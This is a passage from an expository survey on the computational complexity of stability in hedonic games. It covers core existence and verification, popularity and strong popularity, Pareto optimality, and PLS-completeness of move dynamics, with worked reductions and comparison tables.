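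When preferences have no ties, Cechlárová and Hajduková can also decide core existence in polynomial time, by adapting Irving's algorithm for the stable roommates problem, in which agents form pairs. With ties, deciding core existence is NP-complete. But deciding whether a Nash stable or an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete even without ties, so in that case the single-agent notions are harder to decide than the core.

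Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga point out that every stable matching Irving's algorithm finds is also individually stable in the corresponding worst-member game. The hard cases for individual stability are those with no stable matching. An individually stable partition may still exist in these cases, but Irving's algorithm does not help to find it.

Marriage problems are another exception. Gale and Shapley showed in 1962 that when people on two sides rank each other without ties, a matching that no pair would break always exists, and their algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Woeginger notes that this remains true if people can reject some partners. However, deciding whether a Nash stable matching exists is then NP-complete.

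Peters and Elkind suggest that the core is easy in most of these cases because agents lack a preference found in many other games, the preference for being with two almost equally good friends over being with the better one alone. Their hardness proof for the core without ties relies on this preference. Agents who judge a coalition by its worst member lack it because adding the second friend only makes the coalition worse, and it is also absent in matching problems, where larger coalitions are unacceptable.

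### When agents agree on what is best

Some games always have a core stable partition because agents agree on how good each coalition is. In 1988, Farrell and Scotchmer stated a condition of this kind, which Woeginger calls the common ranking property. It holds if every coalition can be given a score such that no agent prefers a lower-scoring coalition to a higher-scoring one.

To find a core stable partition, we start with a coalition that has the highest score. None of its members can do better elsewhere, so they never take part in a blocking coalition. We then remove them and repeat with the remaining agents. Suppose agents are points on a map who form pairs, and each wants a partner as close as possible. The two closest agents form the first pair, the two closest of the rest form the second, and so on. This is fast because there are few pairs to compare.

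Enemy-oriented games also have a common ranking. The score of a clique of mutual friends is its size, and all other coalitions score 0. In the earlier graph, where A, B, C and D are all friends with one another and the remaining friendships are DE, EF and FA, the procedure forms {A, B, C, D} and then {E, F}.

However, each step requires finding a largest clique, which is NP-hard. Any other method must also find one, because every core stable partition contains a largest clique. Otherwise, everyone would be in a smaller clique, and the members of a largest clique would all gain by forming it. Finding a core stable partition is therefore NP-hard.

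Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete in these games if friendship need not be mutual. Schlueter and Yokoo (2024) note in *Friend- and Enemy-oriented Hedonic Games with Strangers* that this follows from Brandt and colleagues' result for additively separable games with one positive and one negative value. If friendship is mutual, the values are symmetric, so a Nash stable partition always exists.

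The strict core can be empty in enemy-oriented games. Suppose B is friends with A and C, who are enemies. If B is with A, then C gains by forming a pair with B, who is indifferent between the two. If B is with C, then A gains in the same way. Schlueter and Yokoo report a proof by Rey that deciding whether the strict core is empty is DP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as questions that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition, such as whether the largest clique in a graph has exactly k vertices. Woeginger suspected that the problem might even be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

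Restricting who can communicate can also guarantee a core stable partition. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) studies games in which the members of a coalition must form a connected part of a communication network. If the network has no cycles, the core is nonempty whatever the agents' preferences. An algorithm by Demange finds a core stable partition, but it goes through every connected coalition. A line of 50 agents has only 1,275 connected coalitions, while a network in which one central agent is linked to 49 others who have no other links has more than 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

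The paper proves that finding a core stable partition is NP-hard in such a star, even with symmetric enemy-oriented preferences. For instance, if everyone is friends with the central agent, a core stable partition must place her in a largest clique of friends. An individually stable partition is much easier to find because the algorithm considers only some of the connected coalitions.

### Easy to find but hard to check

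In friend-oriented games, each agent first wants as many friends as possible in her group, and then as few enemies as possible. These games always have a core stable partition, and a computer can find one quickly. Friendship need not be mutual, so we draw an arrow from each agent to each of her friends. A strongly connected component is a set of agents who can all reach one another by following arrows, and which cannot be enlarged without losing this property. Dimitrov and colleagues showed in 2006 that the partition into these components is core stable.

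To see why, suppose that some coalition S blocks this partition. Some component C with members in S has no arrows to any other such component, since otherwise some of these components would form a cycle and so be a single component. The members of S who come from C therefore have no friends in S outside C.

- If S includes only part of C, at least one of these members has a friend in C who is not in S, because arrows connect all of C. She has fewer friends in S than in C and would lose by joining.
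- If S includes all of C, its members have the same friends in S as before and at least as many enemies, so they do not gain.

In both cases some member of S does not gain, so S does not block. Finding the components takes time linear in the number of agents and arrows.

Other partitions can be core stable too. In an example from Woeginger, A₁ and A₂ are mutual friends, as are B₁ and B₂. A₁ also likes B₁, and B₂ also likes A₂. All four agents form one component, but the partition {A₁, A₂}, {B₁, B₂} is also core stable. A₂ and B₁ cannot do better, because each is with their only friend and no enemies. A₁ and B₂ could each gain only by being in a coalition with both A₂ and B₁.

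Comparing an arbitrary partition with the components therefore does not tell us whether the partition is core stable. Woeginger conjectured that some other polynomial-time check exists. Chen and colleagues refuted this conjecture, assuming P does not equal NP, in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* by proving that verifying core stability is coNP-complete in friend-oriented games.

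The proof starts from Exact Cover by 3-Sets and controls the size of a blocking coalition. If there are six elements, the partition to be checked places each element's agent in a coalition with 54 private companions, one friend and 53 enemies. She has only one friend outside this coalition, so she gains from a new coalition only if it has at most 54 members.

Her companions never join a blocking coalition. They form a ring in which each likes the next, so if one joined, all of them would have to. The coalition would then be too large for them to have fewer enemies than before.

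A chain of friendships links each element agent to the next, so a blocking coalition that includes one must include all six. Each link also requires agents who represent a permitted triple containing the element, and those agents join only if the agents for the triple's other two elements do. The permitted triples in a blocking coalition therefore cover every element. An exact cover requires 54 agents, nine per element. If two triples overlapped, the coalition would need more agents, and the element agents would not gain. So a blocking coalition exists exactly when an exact cover does.

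Checking whether a partition is stable can be harder than finding a stable one, because a search algorithm can choose a partition whose stability follows from a general proof, while a verification algorithm must handle any partition it is given. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could protect a stable arrangement against manipulation, since it is computationally hard for agents to work out whether they could gain by leaving together.

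Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete in friend-oriented games, where one agent can still keep joining another that keeps leaving. Chen and colleagues proved that if the game also has neutral agents, even deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete.

### Small coalitions and few cycles

A problem that is hard in general may be easy when some feature of the input is small. Parameterised complexity treats the size of this feature, k, separately from the length of the input, n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f can grow very fast but the exponent c does not depend on k. An algorithm that takes time nᵏ also runs in polynomial time for each fixed k, but it soon becomes impractical as k grows. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, nᵏ is 10³⁰, while 2ᵏ · n is about a million.

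For friend-oriented games, Chen and colleagues study three such features:

- the size of the largest coalition in the given partition
- the maximum degree, which is the largest number of others with whom any agent has a friendship in either direction
- the feedback arc number, which is the smallest number of arrows we must remove to leave no cycles.

Verifying that no coalition blocks a partition is easier when the partition's coalitions are small. An algorithm can first look for a blocking coalition in which every member gains friends. It starts with all agents and repeatedly deletes anyone who does not have more friends among those who remain than in her present coalition. Any agents left at the end form a blocking coalition. If none are left, every blocking coalition has a member who gains no friends and must therefore have fewer enemies than before, so the coalition is smaller than her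 present one. The algorithm then only has to check coalitions up to the size of the largest one in the partition. For 50 agents in groups of at most three, that is at most 20,875 coalitions.

The number of coalitions to try grows quickly with this size, and Chen and colleagues show that verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to it. Verification becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the maximum degree or the feedback arc number is also small.

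Without a limit on coalition size, verifying core stability can be hard even when the friendship graph is very sparse or nearly acyclic. If the graph has no cycles, verification is easy because the only core stable partition puts each agent in a coalition alone. Adding a single arrow that creates cycles is enough to make verification coNP-complete.

| Restriction on a friend-oriented game | Verifying core stability |
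|---|---|
| Maximum degree 2 | polynomial time |
| Maximum degree 4 | coNP-complete |
| Mutual friendships, maximum degree 4 | polynomial time |
| Mutual friendships, maximum degree 8 | coNP-complete |
| No cycles | polynomial time |
| Feedback arc number 1 | coNP-complete |
| Coalitions of bounded size | polynomial time for each fixed bound |
| Bounded coalition size and bounded degree | fixed-parameter tractable |
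| Bounded coalition size and feedback arc number | fixed-parameter tractable |

Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists takes polynomial time if the feedback arc number is at most 2 and is NP-hard if it is 3. With neutral agents, most such restrictions no longer make core problems easier. Verifying that a partition is in the core remains coNP-complete even if coalition size, maximum degree and feedback arc number are all bounded at once.

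### Relationships that involve a few central agents

For additively separable games with symmetric values, we can draw an edge between any two agents who do not value each other at 0. The vertex cover number is the smallest number of agents we can choose so that every edge involves at least one of them. If it is 2, there are two central agents, and the others have edges only to these two. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis prove in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* that verifying core stability is coNP-complete even in this case, although most graph problems are easy under such a strong restriction.

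The proof starts from Partition, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 16, the central agents are x and y, who value each other at 16.1. Agent x and her partner x′ value each other at 24, and y and her partner y′ value each other at 8. Each number also has an agent. The agent for 8, for example, has a mutual value of 8.1 with x and −8 with y.

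The partition to check consists of {x, x′}, {y, y′} and each number agent alone. The coalition of x, y and the agent for 8 blocks this partition.

| Agent | Utility now | Utility in the blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|
| x | 24 | 16.1 + 8.1 = 24.2 |
| y | 8 | 16.1 − 8 = 8.1 |
| the agent for 8 | 0 | 8.1 − 8 = 0.1 |

Agent x gains only if she is with y and the chosen numbers add up to at least 8, while y gains only if they add up to at most 8. A blocking coalition therefore exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to 8, which is half the total.

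Partition is hard only if the numbers can be extremely large. If the values are of moderate size, an algorithm by Hanaka and colleagues can verify core stability in polynomial time for any fixed vertex cover number. But verification can be difficult even without large values. If all values are 1 or −1, it is probably still not fixed-parameter tractable for tree-depth, which is the number of rounds needed to dismantle a graph by removing one vertex from every connected piece in each round.

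Verification takes polynomial time on trees (connected graphs without cycles), however large the values are. The algorithm works from the ends of the branches towards a root. For each agent, it calculates the most she could get from a coalition with agents further from the root, all of whom must gain. No edges connect different branches, so the algorithm can decide separately whether to include each one.

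For core existence, Hanaka and colleagues use a version of Partition with an opponent. We choose numbers from one list, and the opponent then chooses from another, trying to make all the chosen numbers add up to half the sum of both lists. Suppose our list is 1 and 2 and hers is 2 and 3, so the target is 4. If we choose only 2, she adds her 2 and succeeds. If we choose nothing, she can reach only 0, 2, 3 or 5, so she fails.

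The corresponding game has two central agents, each with a copy of the six-agent No-instance attached to her. These copies force the central agents into different coalitions. The agents for our numbers can join either coalition, which represents our choice. A blocking coalition includes both central agents and the agents for the opponent's choice. The two central agents and five agents from each copy form a vertex cover, so the game's vertex cover number is at most 12. Core existence is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if every relationship involves at least one of just 12 agents.

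The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if both the maximum degree and the treewidth are small. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. Even then, core existence takes much longer to decide than core verification. If p is the product of treewidth and maximum degree, the running time grows roughly like 2 to the power p for verification and 2 to the power 2ᵖ for existence. Ignoring constants, p = 10 gives about a thousand for verification and a number with more than 300 digits for existence. Hanaka and colleagues show that a substantially better dependence on treewidth is unlikely, even when the degree is bounded. For Nash existence, they cite an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than exponentially in treewidth plus maximum degree.

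### The classes compared

The gap is widest in additively separable games with symmetric values, where a Nash stable partition always exists but deciding whether a core stable partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as Peters showed. In the table, "always" means that every game in the class has a stable partition. The marriage and roommates problems allow unacceptable partners but no ties.

| Class of game | Core verification | Core existence | Nash existence |
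|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of acceptable coalitions | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferences over size | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Approved and disapproved sizes | polynomial | always | NP-complete |
| Best member, no ties | polynomial | always | polynomial |
| Best member, with ties | polynomial | NP-complete | left open by Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga |
| Worst member, no ties | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
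| Worst member, with ties | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stable marriage | polynomial | always | NP-complete |
| Stable roommates | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Friend-oriented | coNP-complete | always; easy to find | NP-complete |
| Enemy-oriented | coNP-complete | always; NP-hard to find | NP-complete |
| Additively separable | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
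| Additively separable, symmetric values | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | always |
| Fractional | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

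## How hard are popularity and other tests that involve many agents at once?

A blocking coalition needs only its own members' consent. Other stability notions that involve many agents at once take the remaining agents' preferences into account or let the deviating agents join different coalitions. In additively separable games, these notions are as hard to verify as the core. The complexity of deciding whether a partition that satisfies them exists varies much more, from trivial to Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

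### Putting partitions to a vote

A partition is popular if no other partition beats it in a head-to-head vote among the agents. Each agent votes for the partition that puts her in the coalition she prefers, and abstains if she is indifferent. Gärdenfors introduced the idea for matching problems in 1975.

The 18-agent game from the reduction from Clique shows how popularity differs from the core. Agents A, B, C and D block the partition, but each leaves two companions behind, and the old partition wins a vote eight to four. No other partition can beat it, because each companion's only favourite coalition is her current one, so both companions lose whenever their vertex gains from a change. The partition is therefore popular whether or not the graph has a clique of four, and proving that popularity is hard to verify requires a different reduction.

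A core stable partition can also be unpopular. Suppose agents a and b each value c at 1, c values each of them at −1, and a and b value each other at 0. If all three are alone, no coalition blocks, because a and b gain nothing by pairing up and c would be worse off with either of them. But a and b both prefer the grand coalition, so it wins the vote by two to one.

Some games, such as the one with five agents at the round table, have no popular partition. Each agent values her right-hand neighbour at 1, her left-hand neighbour at 2 and the other two at −4.

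- If three agents in a row form a coalition, the one in the middle gets 3 and the other two get −3 and −2. Splitting them into single agents wins by two votes to one.
- In any other coalition of three or more, and in any pair of agents who are not neighbours, every member has negative utility. Splitting the coalition wins unanimously among its members.
- In the remaining partitions, everyone is alone or with one neighbour, and at least one agent aᵢ is alone. If aᵢ₊₁ joins her, both gain and at most one agent, the former partner of aᵢ₊₁, loses.

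Every partition therefore loses to some other partition. Condorcet described such cycles of majority decisions in elections in 1785.

To prove that a partition is not popular, one only needs to show a rival that beats it, so verification is in coNP. Gilboa credits Brandt and Bullinger with proving in 2022 that verification is coNP-complete in additively separable and fractional games. The existence problem asks whether there is a partition that no rival beats, which again has the form "is there an x such that for every y". Bullinger and Gilboa proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in both classes, like the existence problem for the core. In fractional games, this holds even if no agent values another negatively.

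In a hardness proof of this kind, the opponent replies with a rival partition instead of a blocking coalition. For the core, the opponent only has to satisfy the members of one coalition, but for popularity the agents outside that coalition vote too. The values must therefore be chosen so that their votes do not outweigh those of the agents who represent the formula.

Limiting the size of coalitions makes the core easy to verify. It does not do the same for popularity, which compares a partition with every other partition, because there are still exponentially many of them. Verifying popularity is coNP-complete even if coalitions have at most three members and all agents rank coalitions in the same strict order. Under these conditions, a core stable partition always exists and is easy to find.

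### At most one winner

A partition is strongly popular if it beats every other partition, without ties. A game has at most one strongly popular partition, because two of them would each have to beat the other.

Brandt and Bullinger showed that verifying strong popularity is also coNP-complete in additively separable and fractional games. They proved that the existence problem is coNP-hard, but its exact complexity remained open. One obstacle was that a game can have at most one strongly popular partition. Reductions usually turn each solution of the original problem into a separate solution of the new one. That cannot work here, because a formula with an opponent can have many winning choices of x.

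*Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᵖ* (Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that having a unique solution also makes such problems easier. The proof builds on a result by Erdős about tournaments, and its main idea is that the opponent can prepare her replies in advance.

Suppose a game has no strongly popular partition. We hold a vote between every two partitions and break ties by a fixed rule. Some partition then wins against at least half of the others. We put it on a list, set aside the partitions it defeats, and repeat with the rest. Each round removes at least half of the remaining partitions, so with 50 agents none are left after 158 rounds. Every partition that is not on the list fails to beat one that is. For each partition on the list, we add another that it fails to beat. The final list has at most 316 entries, and no partition in the game beats all the others on it.

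This list refutes every candidate, so the opponent does not need to know which partition we choose. The argument fails for ordinary popularity because a popular partition may tie with its rivals. The list would have to include, for every partition, another that defeats it outright, and if most votes are tied, there may be no short list that does.

Problems in which both answers have short proofs of this kind form the class S₂ᵖ. If the answer is yes, some x succeeds against every y, and if the answer is no, some y succeeds against every x. S₂ᵖ is contained in Σ₂ᵖ and in Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂ᵖ. If S₂ᵖ contained a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would be equal, which most complexity theorists think is false.

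Gilboa and colleagues also define a smaller class, PCW (Polynomial Condorcet Winner). It consists of all problems that reduce to deciding whether some candidate in an election beats every other one in a majority vote. In this election, the candidates are all strings of n bits, and each voter is a circuit of logic gates that calculates a score for any candidate. PCW is contained in S₂ᵖ and contains Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. Since Pᴺᴾ includes both NP and coNP, a PCW-complete problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists and, in all likelihood, easier than deciding whether a core stable one does.

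The complexity of a problem can depend on whether more than one solution is possible. For example, take a circuit that gives every string of n bits a number. Deciding whether one string has a higher number than all the others is Pᴺᴾ-complete. An algorithm can find the highest number by binary search with an NP oracle, then ask the oracle whether two strings share that number. If we ask instead whether some string has a number different from all the others, many strings may qualify, and the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

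### From circuits to agents

Gilboa proved in 2026 that deciding whether a strongly popular partition exists is PCW-complete in both additively separable and fractional games. The problem is in PCW because a circuit can calculate an agent's utility in any partition. To prove hardness, Gilboa turns an election among circuits into a hedonic game.

More than half of the agents in this game form a bloc. They want to be together and to have all the voters with them, so a partition that separates them loses. Every input bit and every gate has one agent for the value 1 and one for the value 0. Its value is that of the agent who joins the bloc, while the other joins an outside agent whom she likes just as much as the bloc. These agents are therefore indifferent between all partitions that represent a string and the correct output of every gate, so only the voters' preferences determine which of these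 partitions wins.

In the additively separable version, a voter values the agents for the output bits of her circuit at 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the output is 101, she gets 8 + 2 = 10, and if it is 011, she gets 4 + 2 = 6. She therefore prefers whichever string her circuit gives the higher score.

The m voters might all like a partition in which some gate has the wrong value. Gilboa therefore gives each bit and gate agent m replicas, who share her preferences about outsiders and want to stay with her. A partition with a wrong gate then loses at least m + 1 votes, more than the m voters can offset.

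The fractional version needs different values, because adding an agent whom a member values at 0 lowers that member's average. Gilboa sets the values so that every agent except the voters gets utility exactly 1 in each partition that represents a string. Adding someone whom such an agent values at 1 then leaves her utility unchanged, so 1 replaces 0 as the neutral value. The main coalition also has the same size in all these partitions, so a voter's utility depends only on her circuit's output.

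The fractional result holds even if all values are non-negative. In additively separable games, this restriction makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. Every agent gets its highest possible utility in the grand coalition, so no other partition can be strongly popular. To test the grand coalition, we draw an edge between two agents if at least one values the other positively. The grand coalition is strongly popular exactly when this graph is connected. If the graph is disconnected, splitting off one of its connected components changes nobody's utility, so the new partition ties with the grand coalition. If it is connected, every other partition cuts an edge and makes some agent worse off.

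In the earlier game with two groups of three, the grand coalition is strongly popular if we add the values, because the graph is connected. If we then divide the sum by coalition size, everyone prefers her own group, and the grand coalition loses to the two separate groups by six votes to none.

Verifying that a partition is strongly popular is therefore coNP-complete, but deciding whether such a partition exists is not expected to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The existence problem has the same quantifiers as the core's, but a strongly popular partition must win so many votes that, if none exists, an opponent can choose in advance a response that works against every candidate.

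### Voting on one agent's move

Popularity becomes much easier to check if a partition is compared only with those that differ from it by one agent's move. In *Clustering via Hedonic Games*, Csáji, Gundert and colleagues study two versions of popularity restricted in this way. They treat data points as agents whose friends are similar points and whose enemies are dissimilar ones, and look for clusters that a majority would not want to change by moving a single point.

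A partition is locally popular if no move by a single agent wins a majority vote among all agents. It is locally stable if no such move both wins the vote and benefits the moving agent. Every locally popular partition is therefore locally stable. Both notions use one joint vote, in which the moving agent's vote counts like any other, unlike the rules that require separate majorities in the two coalitions. An algorithm can check a given partition of n agents by counting at most n votes on each of at most n² moves, so the existence problems are in NP.

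Csáji and colleagues determine the complexity for games with friends, enemies and neutral agents. In balanced games, a friend counts as 1 and an enemy as −1. Of the other two versions, one gives absolute priority to friends and the other to enemies. "Always" in the table means that every game has such a partition and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one.

| Type of game | Relations | Locally stable partition | Locally popular partition |
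|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | mutual | always | always |
| Balanced | not necessarily mutual | always | NP-complete |
| Friends first | not necessarily mutual | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Enemies first | not necessarily mutual | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The total utility of all agents explains the two positive results for balanced games. When one agent moves, every other agent gains or loses at most one friend or enemy, so each of their utilities changes by at most 1. The sum of these changes therefore equals the votes for the move minus the votes against it, excluding the mover's vote.

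If relations are mutual, the moving agent's own utility changes by this same amount, because every friend or enemy she gains or loses also gains or loses her. A move that wins the vote therefore raises the total, so a partition with the highest possible total is locally popular.

If relations are not mutual, the highest total still guarantees local stability. The moving agent must gain, and the others' votes must at least balance for the move to win, so the total still rises. But under local popularity, the majority can move an agent against her will. She may lose many friends but has only one vote, so the total can fall.

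One game with seven agents in a circle has no locally popular partition. Each agent regards the next two as friends, the three after them as enemies and the remaining one as neutral. If everyone is together, any agent who leaves to be alone wins the vote by four to two, because she and the three agents who regard her as an enemy vote for the move and the two who regard her as a friend vote against it. If everyone is alone, an agent who joins the next one wins by one to none, because her new partner is neutral towards her. Csáji and colleagues prove that every other partition also has a winning move, and they use this game in a reduction from graph three-colouring.

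They also show that verifying full popularity is coNP-hard in games of this kind. So even under the same majority rule, the difficulty of verification depends on whether one agent or many can move to form the rival partition.

### Changes that hurt nobody

Every game has a Pareto optimal partition. If a partition is not Pareto optimal, we can switch to one that helps someone and hurts nobody. Repeating this never returns us to an earlier partition, and there are finitely many partitions, so the process ends at one that is Pareto optimal.

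The contractual strict core applies the same condition to coalitions that break away. A partition is in it if no coalition can break away and make at least one of its members better off without making someone worse off, either in the coalition or among those left behind. Every Pareto optimal partition is in the contractual strict core, because such a departure would be a Pareto improvement. A Pareto optimal partition always exists, so this existence question is trivial as well.

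Verification is hard for both notions, even when the partition is the grand coalition. Aziz and colleagues proved this in 2010 for additively separable games by a reduction from the Partition problem.

We can again use the numbers 3, 5 and 8, which split into two groups with equal sums, 3 + 5 and 8. The game has one agent for each number and four more agents, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂.

- x₁ and x₂ value each number agent at its number, each of y₁ and y₂ at 8, and each other at −16.
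- y₁ and y₂ value each other at −16.
- All other values are 0.

In the grand coalition, x₁ and x₂ each get 16 + 8 + 8 − 16 = 16, while y₁ and y₂ each get −16. If x₁, y₁ and the agent for 8 leave together, x₁ gets 8 + 8 = 16, and x₂, who stays with y₂ and the agents for 3 and 5, gets 8 + 3 + 5 = 16. Both y-agents rise from −16 to 0 and no agent is worse off, so the grand coalition fails both tests.

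If x₁ and x₂ stay together in such an improvement, each needs all the other agents to get 16, which gives the grand coalition again. If they are apart, their utilities add up to at most 32, so neither can gain unless the other loses. The number agents are always indifferent, so an improvement must help y₁ or y₂, which means separating them. Each x-agent then has one y-agent worth 8 and needs number agents worth another 8. This is possible exactly when the numbers can be divided into two sets with equal sums.

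The hardness in this game depends on the rule that nobody may lose. If x₁ leaves with y₁ and all three number agents, three agents gain (x₁, y₁ and y₂) and only x₂ loses. More agents gain than lose whatever the numbers are, so the grand coalition is always unpopular, and showing this does not require solving Partition.

The single-agent counterpart of the contractual strict core is contractual individual stability. A partition with this property also always exists, but the property can be checked quickly, and Aziz and colleagues found an algorithm that constructs such a partition in polynomial time. The algorithm chooses a leader and adds every unassigned agent she values positively. It then keeps adding agents whom some member likes and no member dislikes. The leader has everyone she likes among the available agents, and each agent added this way has at least one member who would veto her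 departure. The algorithm repeats this with the remaining agents. If a prospective leader would do better in an earlier coalition whose members are all indifferent to her, she joins that coalition instead.

Aziz and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a partition in the contractual strict core. Although verifying such a partition is hard, finding one may not be. In friend-oriented games, for example, it is hard to verify that a partition is in the core but easy to find one that is.

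### Moving to several coalitions at once

Strong Nash stability, which Karakaya introduced, allows a group more kinds of moves than the core does. Members of the group may form new coalitions, join existing ones or swap places, and different members may do different things. Agents outside the group stay where they are and have no veto. A partition is strongly Nash stable if no group can move so that all its members gain. Such a partition is both Nash stable and core stable, because a single agent's move and the formation of one new coalition are special cases of such group moves.

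Even if a game has a partition that is both Nash stable and in the strict core, it may have no strongly Nash stable partition, as a four-agent game from Aziz and Brandl shows. Agents 1 to 4 sit in a circle, and each accepts only a neighbour as a partner, preferring the next agent to the previous one. In the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4}, agents 1 and 3 have their favourite partners, but agents 2 and 4 would both gain by swapping places to form {2, 3}, {4, 1}. Agents 1 and 3 would then gain by swapping back. Both partitions are Nash stable and in the strict core, but the game has no strongly Nash stable partition.

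The reduction from Clique also shows that strong Nash stability is hard to verify in additively separable games. A clique of k vertices gives a blocking coalition. If there is no such clique, every agent is already in one of her most preferred coalitions, so no group can gain however its members move. Verification is also in coNP, because a profitable group move is a short proof that a partition is unstable, so the problem is coNP-complete.

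The existence problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, with the partition as x and the group's move as y. Whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in additively separable games appears to be open. The hardness proofs for the core do not automatically carry over, because a partition that no coalition blocks may still allow a profitable swap.

Aziz and Brandl instead look for conditions that guarantee a strongly Nash stable partition. Their results cover friend-oriented games with mutual friendships, where the core stable partition into components is also strongly Nash stable. In this partition, every agent is with all her friends, so she can gain only by keeping them all and having fewer enemies. If she moves, all her friends must therefore end up with her. Friends who also move need all their own friends with them for the same reason. Friends who stay put remain with every other member of the old coalition who stays put. Her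 new coalition therefore contains her whole old one, so she has at least as many enemies as before.

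## Can agents reach a stable partition by moving one at a time?

An agent's profitable moves are easy to find, so agents can look for a stable partition themselves by moving one at a time for as long as someone can gain. This process may take extremely long or never end, but if it ends, the partition is stable. Such sequences of moves are called dynamics, and their behavior has become a main line of research on single-agent stability. The process is less natural for the core, where even finding the next deviation can be hard.

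### A total that always rises

In additively separable games with symmetric values, the process always ends. Consider four agents with the following values.

| Pair | a, b | b, c | c, d | a, d | a, c | b, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −4 |

Everyone starts alone. The last column below adds up the values of all pairs who share a coalition.

| Move | Mover's utility | Total value of pairs |
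|---|---|---|
| a joins b | from 0 to 3 | from 0 to 3 |
| c joins a and b | from 0 to 1 | from 3 to 4 |
| a leaves to join d | from 0 to 2 | from 4 to 6 |

The result is {a, d}, {b, c}, which is Nash stable. Every move raised the total by exactly the mover's gain. This is true in general. If agent i leaves coalition S for coalition T, pairs that do not include i are unaffected, so the total changes by

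Σ v(i, j) over all j in T, minus Σ v(i, j) over all other j in S.

The first sum is i's new utility and the second is her old one. Other agents may lose utility (b's falls from 7 to 4 when a leaves), but the total still rises, so no partition can occur twice. Since there are finitely many partitions, the moves must end in one that is Nash stable.

A quantity that rises with every move is called a potential function. Bogomolnaia and Jackson used this one to show that symmetric games always have a Nash stable partition. The argument also works when agents can veto moves, because vetoes only rule out some moves. Bullinger and colleagues extend it to games with limits on coalition size, provided that no agent may leave a coalition if that would make it too small. Their potential function is the sum of all agents' utilities, which counts every pair twice and so rises by twice the mover's gain.

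The final partition depends on the order of moves. After a joins b, agent c could also join d, which would give her 2 instead of 1. The resulting partition, {a, b}, {c, d}, is also Nash stable, but its total is only 5. The moves lead to a local maximum, a partition whose total no single profitable move can raise, but another partition may have a higher total.

### Why the moves can take so long

Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so if the values are whole numbers between −10 and 10, the total cannot exceed 12,250. Each move raises the total by at least 1, so agents who start alone make at most 12,250 moves. If the values can have 30 digits, this upper bound rises above 10³³ moves, although the description of the game is only about fifteen times as long.

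A stable partition always exists in these games, so NP-completeness cannot describe how hard it is to find one. Researchers instead use the class PLS (polynomial local search). In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. Polynomial-time algorithms must exist for producing a first candidate, calculating any candidate's score, and finding a better neighbour if there is one. Here the candidates are partitions, the score is the total value of pairs, and a partition's neighbours are those reachable by one allowed move.

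A PLS problem is PLS-complete if every other PLS problem reduces to it in a way that translates its local optima back into local optima of the original problem. PLS-complete problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would imply NP = coNP. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most researchers believe none exists.

Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, show that finding a Nash stable partition is PLS-complete. Unless every PLS problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find such a partition in polynomial time, even one that doesn't simulate the agents' moves. Under the same assumption, some games need more than polynomially many moves, since otherwise simulating the moves would be a polynomial-time algorithm.

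The proof starts from party affiliation games, in which each agent must join one of two parties and prefers the one whose other members have the higher total value to her. Schäffer and Yannakakis had proved that finding a stable outcome is PLS-complete even if all values are negative. But in a hedonic game with only negative values, it is stable for every agent to stay alone. Gairing and Savani therefore add two agents whom all the others like but who strongly dislike each other.

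Suppose x and y value each other at −1, y and z at −2, and x and z at −3. Each of the two new agents has a mutual value of 7 with x, y and z, and the new agents value each other at −22. The dislikes among x, y and z add up to 6, which is less than 7, so each of the three wants to be with one of the new agents. A new agent gets at most 21 from x, y and z, which is not enough to offset the −22, so the new agents stay apart. Every Nash stable partition therefore has exactly two coalitions, as in the party game. In this example, x and y are in one coalition and z is in the other.

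### Which vetoes make the search easy

Finding an individually stable partition is also PLS-complete, but this is harder to prove because a single enemy can keep an agent out of a coalition. If only two coalitions may form, the problem is easy. An algorithm can first place every agent who has an enemy so that at least one of her enemies is in the other coalition and vetoes her move. It can then place the remaining agents, who have no enemies, with a standard minimum-cut algorithm that makes the total as high as possible. The hardness proof uses five coalitions, and Gairing and Savani leave open the cases of three and four.

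They also consider rules that let coalition members vote on the move or add up their values for the moving agent. The table shows how hard it is to find a stable partition in a symmetric game under each combination of rules. "Open" marks the cases they did not settle.

| Rule for leaving | No restriction on joining | Veto on joining | Vote on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
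| Members' values for her must not add up to more than 0 | PLS-complete | polynomial time | open |
| Veto | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Vote | open | polynomial time | polynomial time if both votes need more than half |

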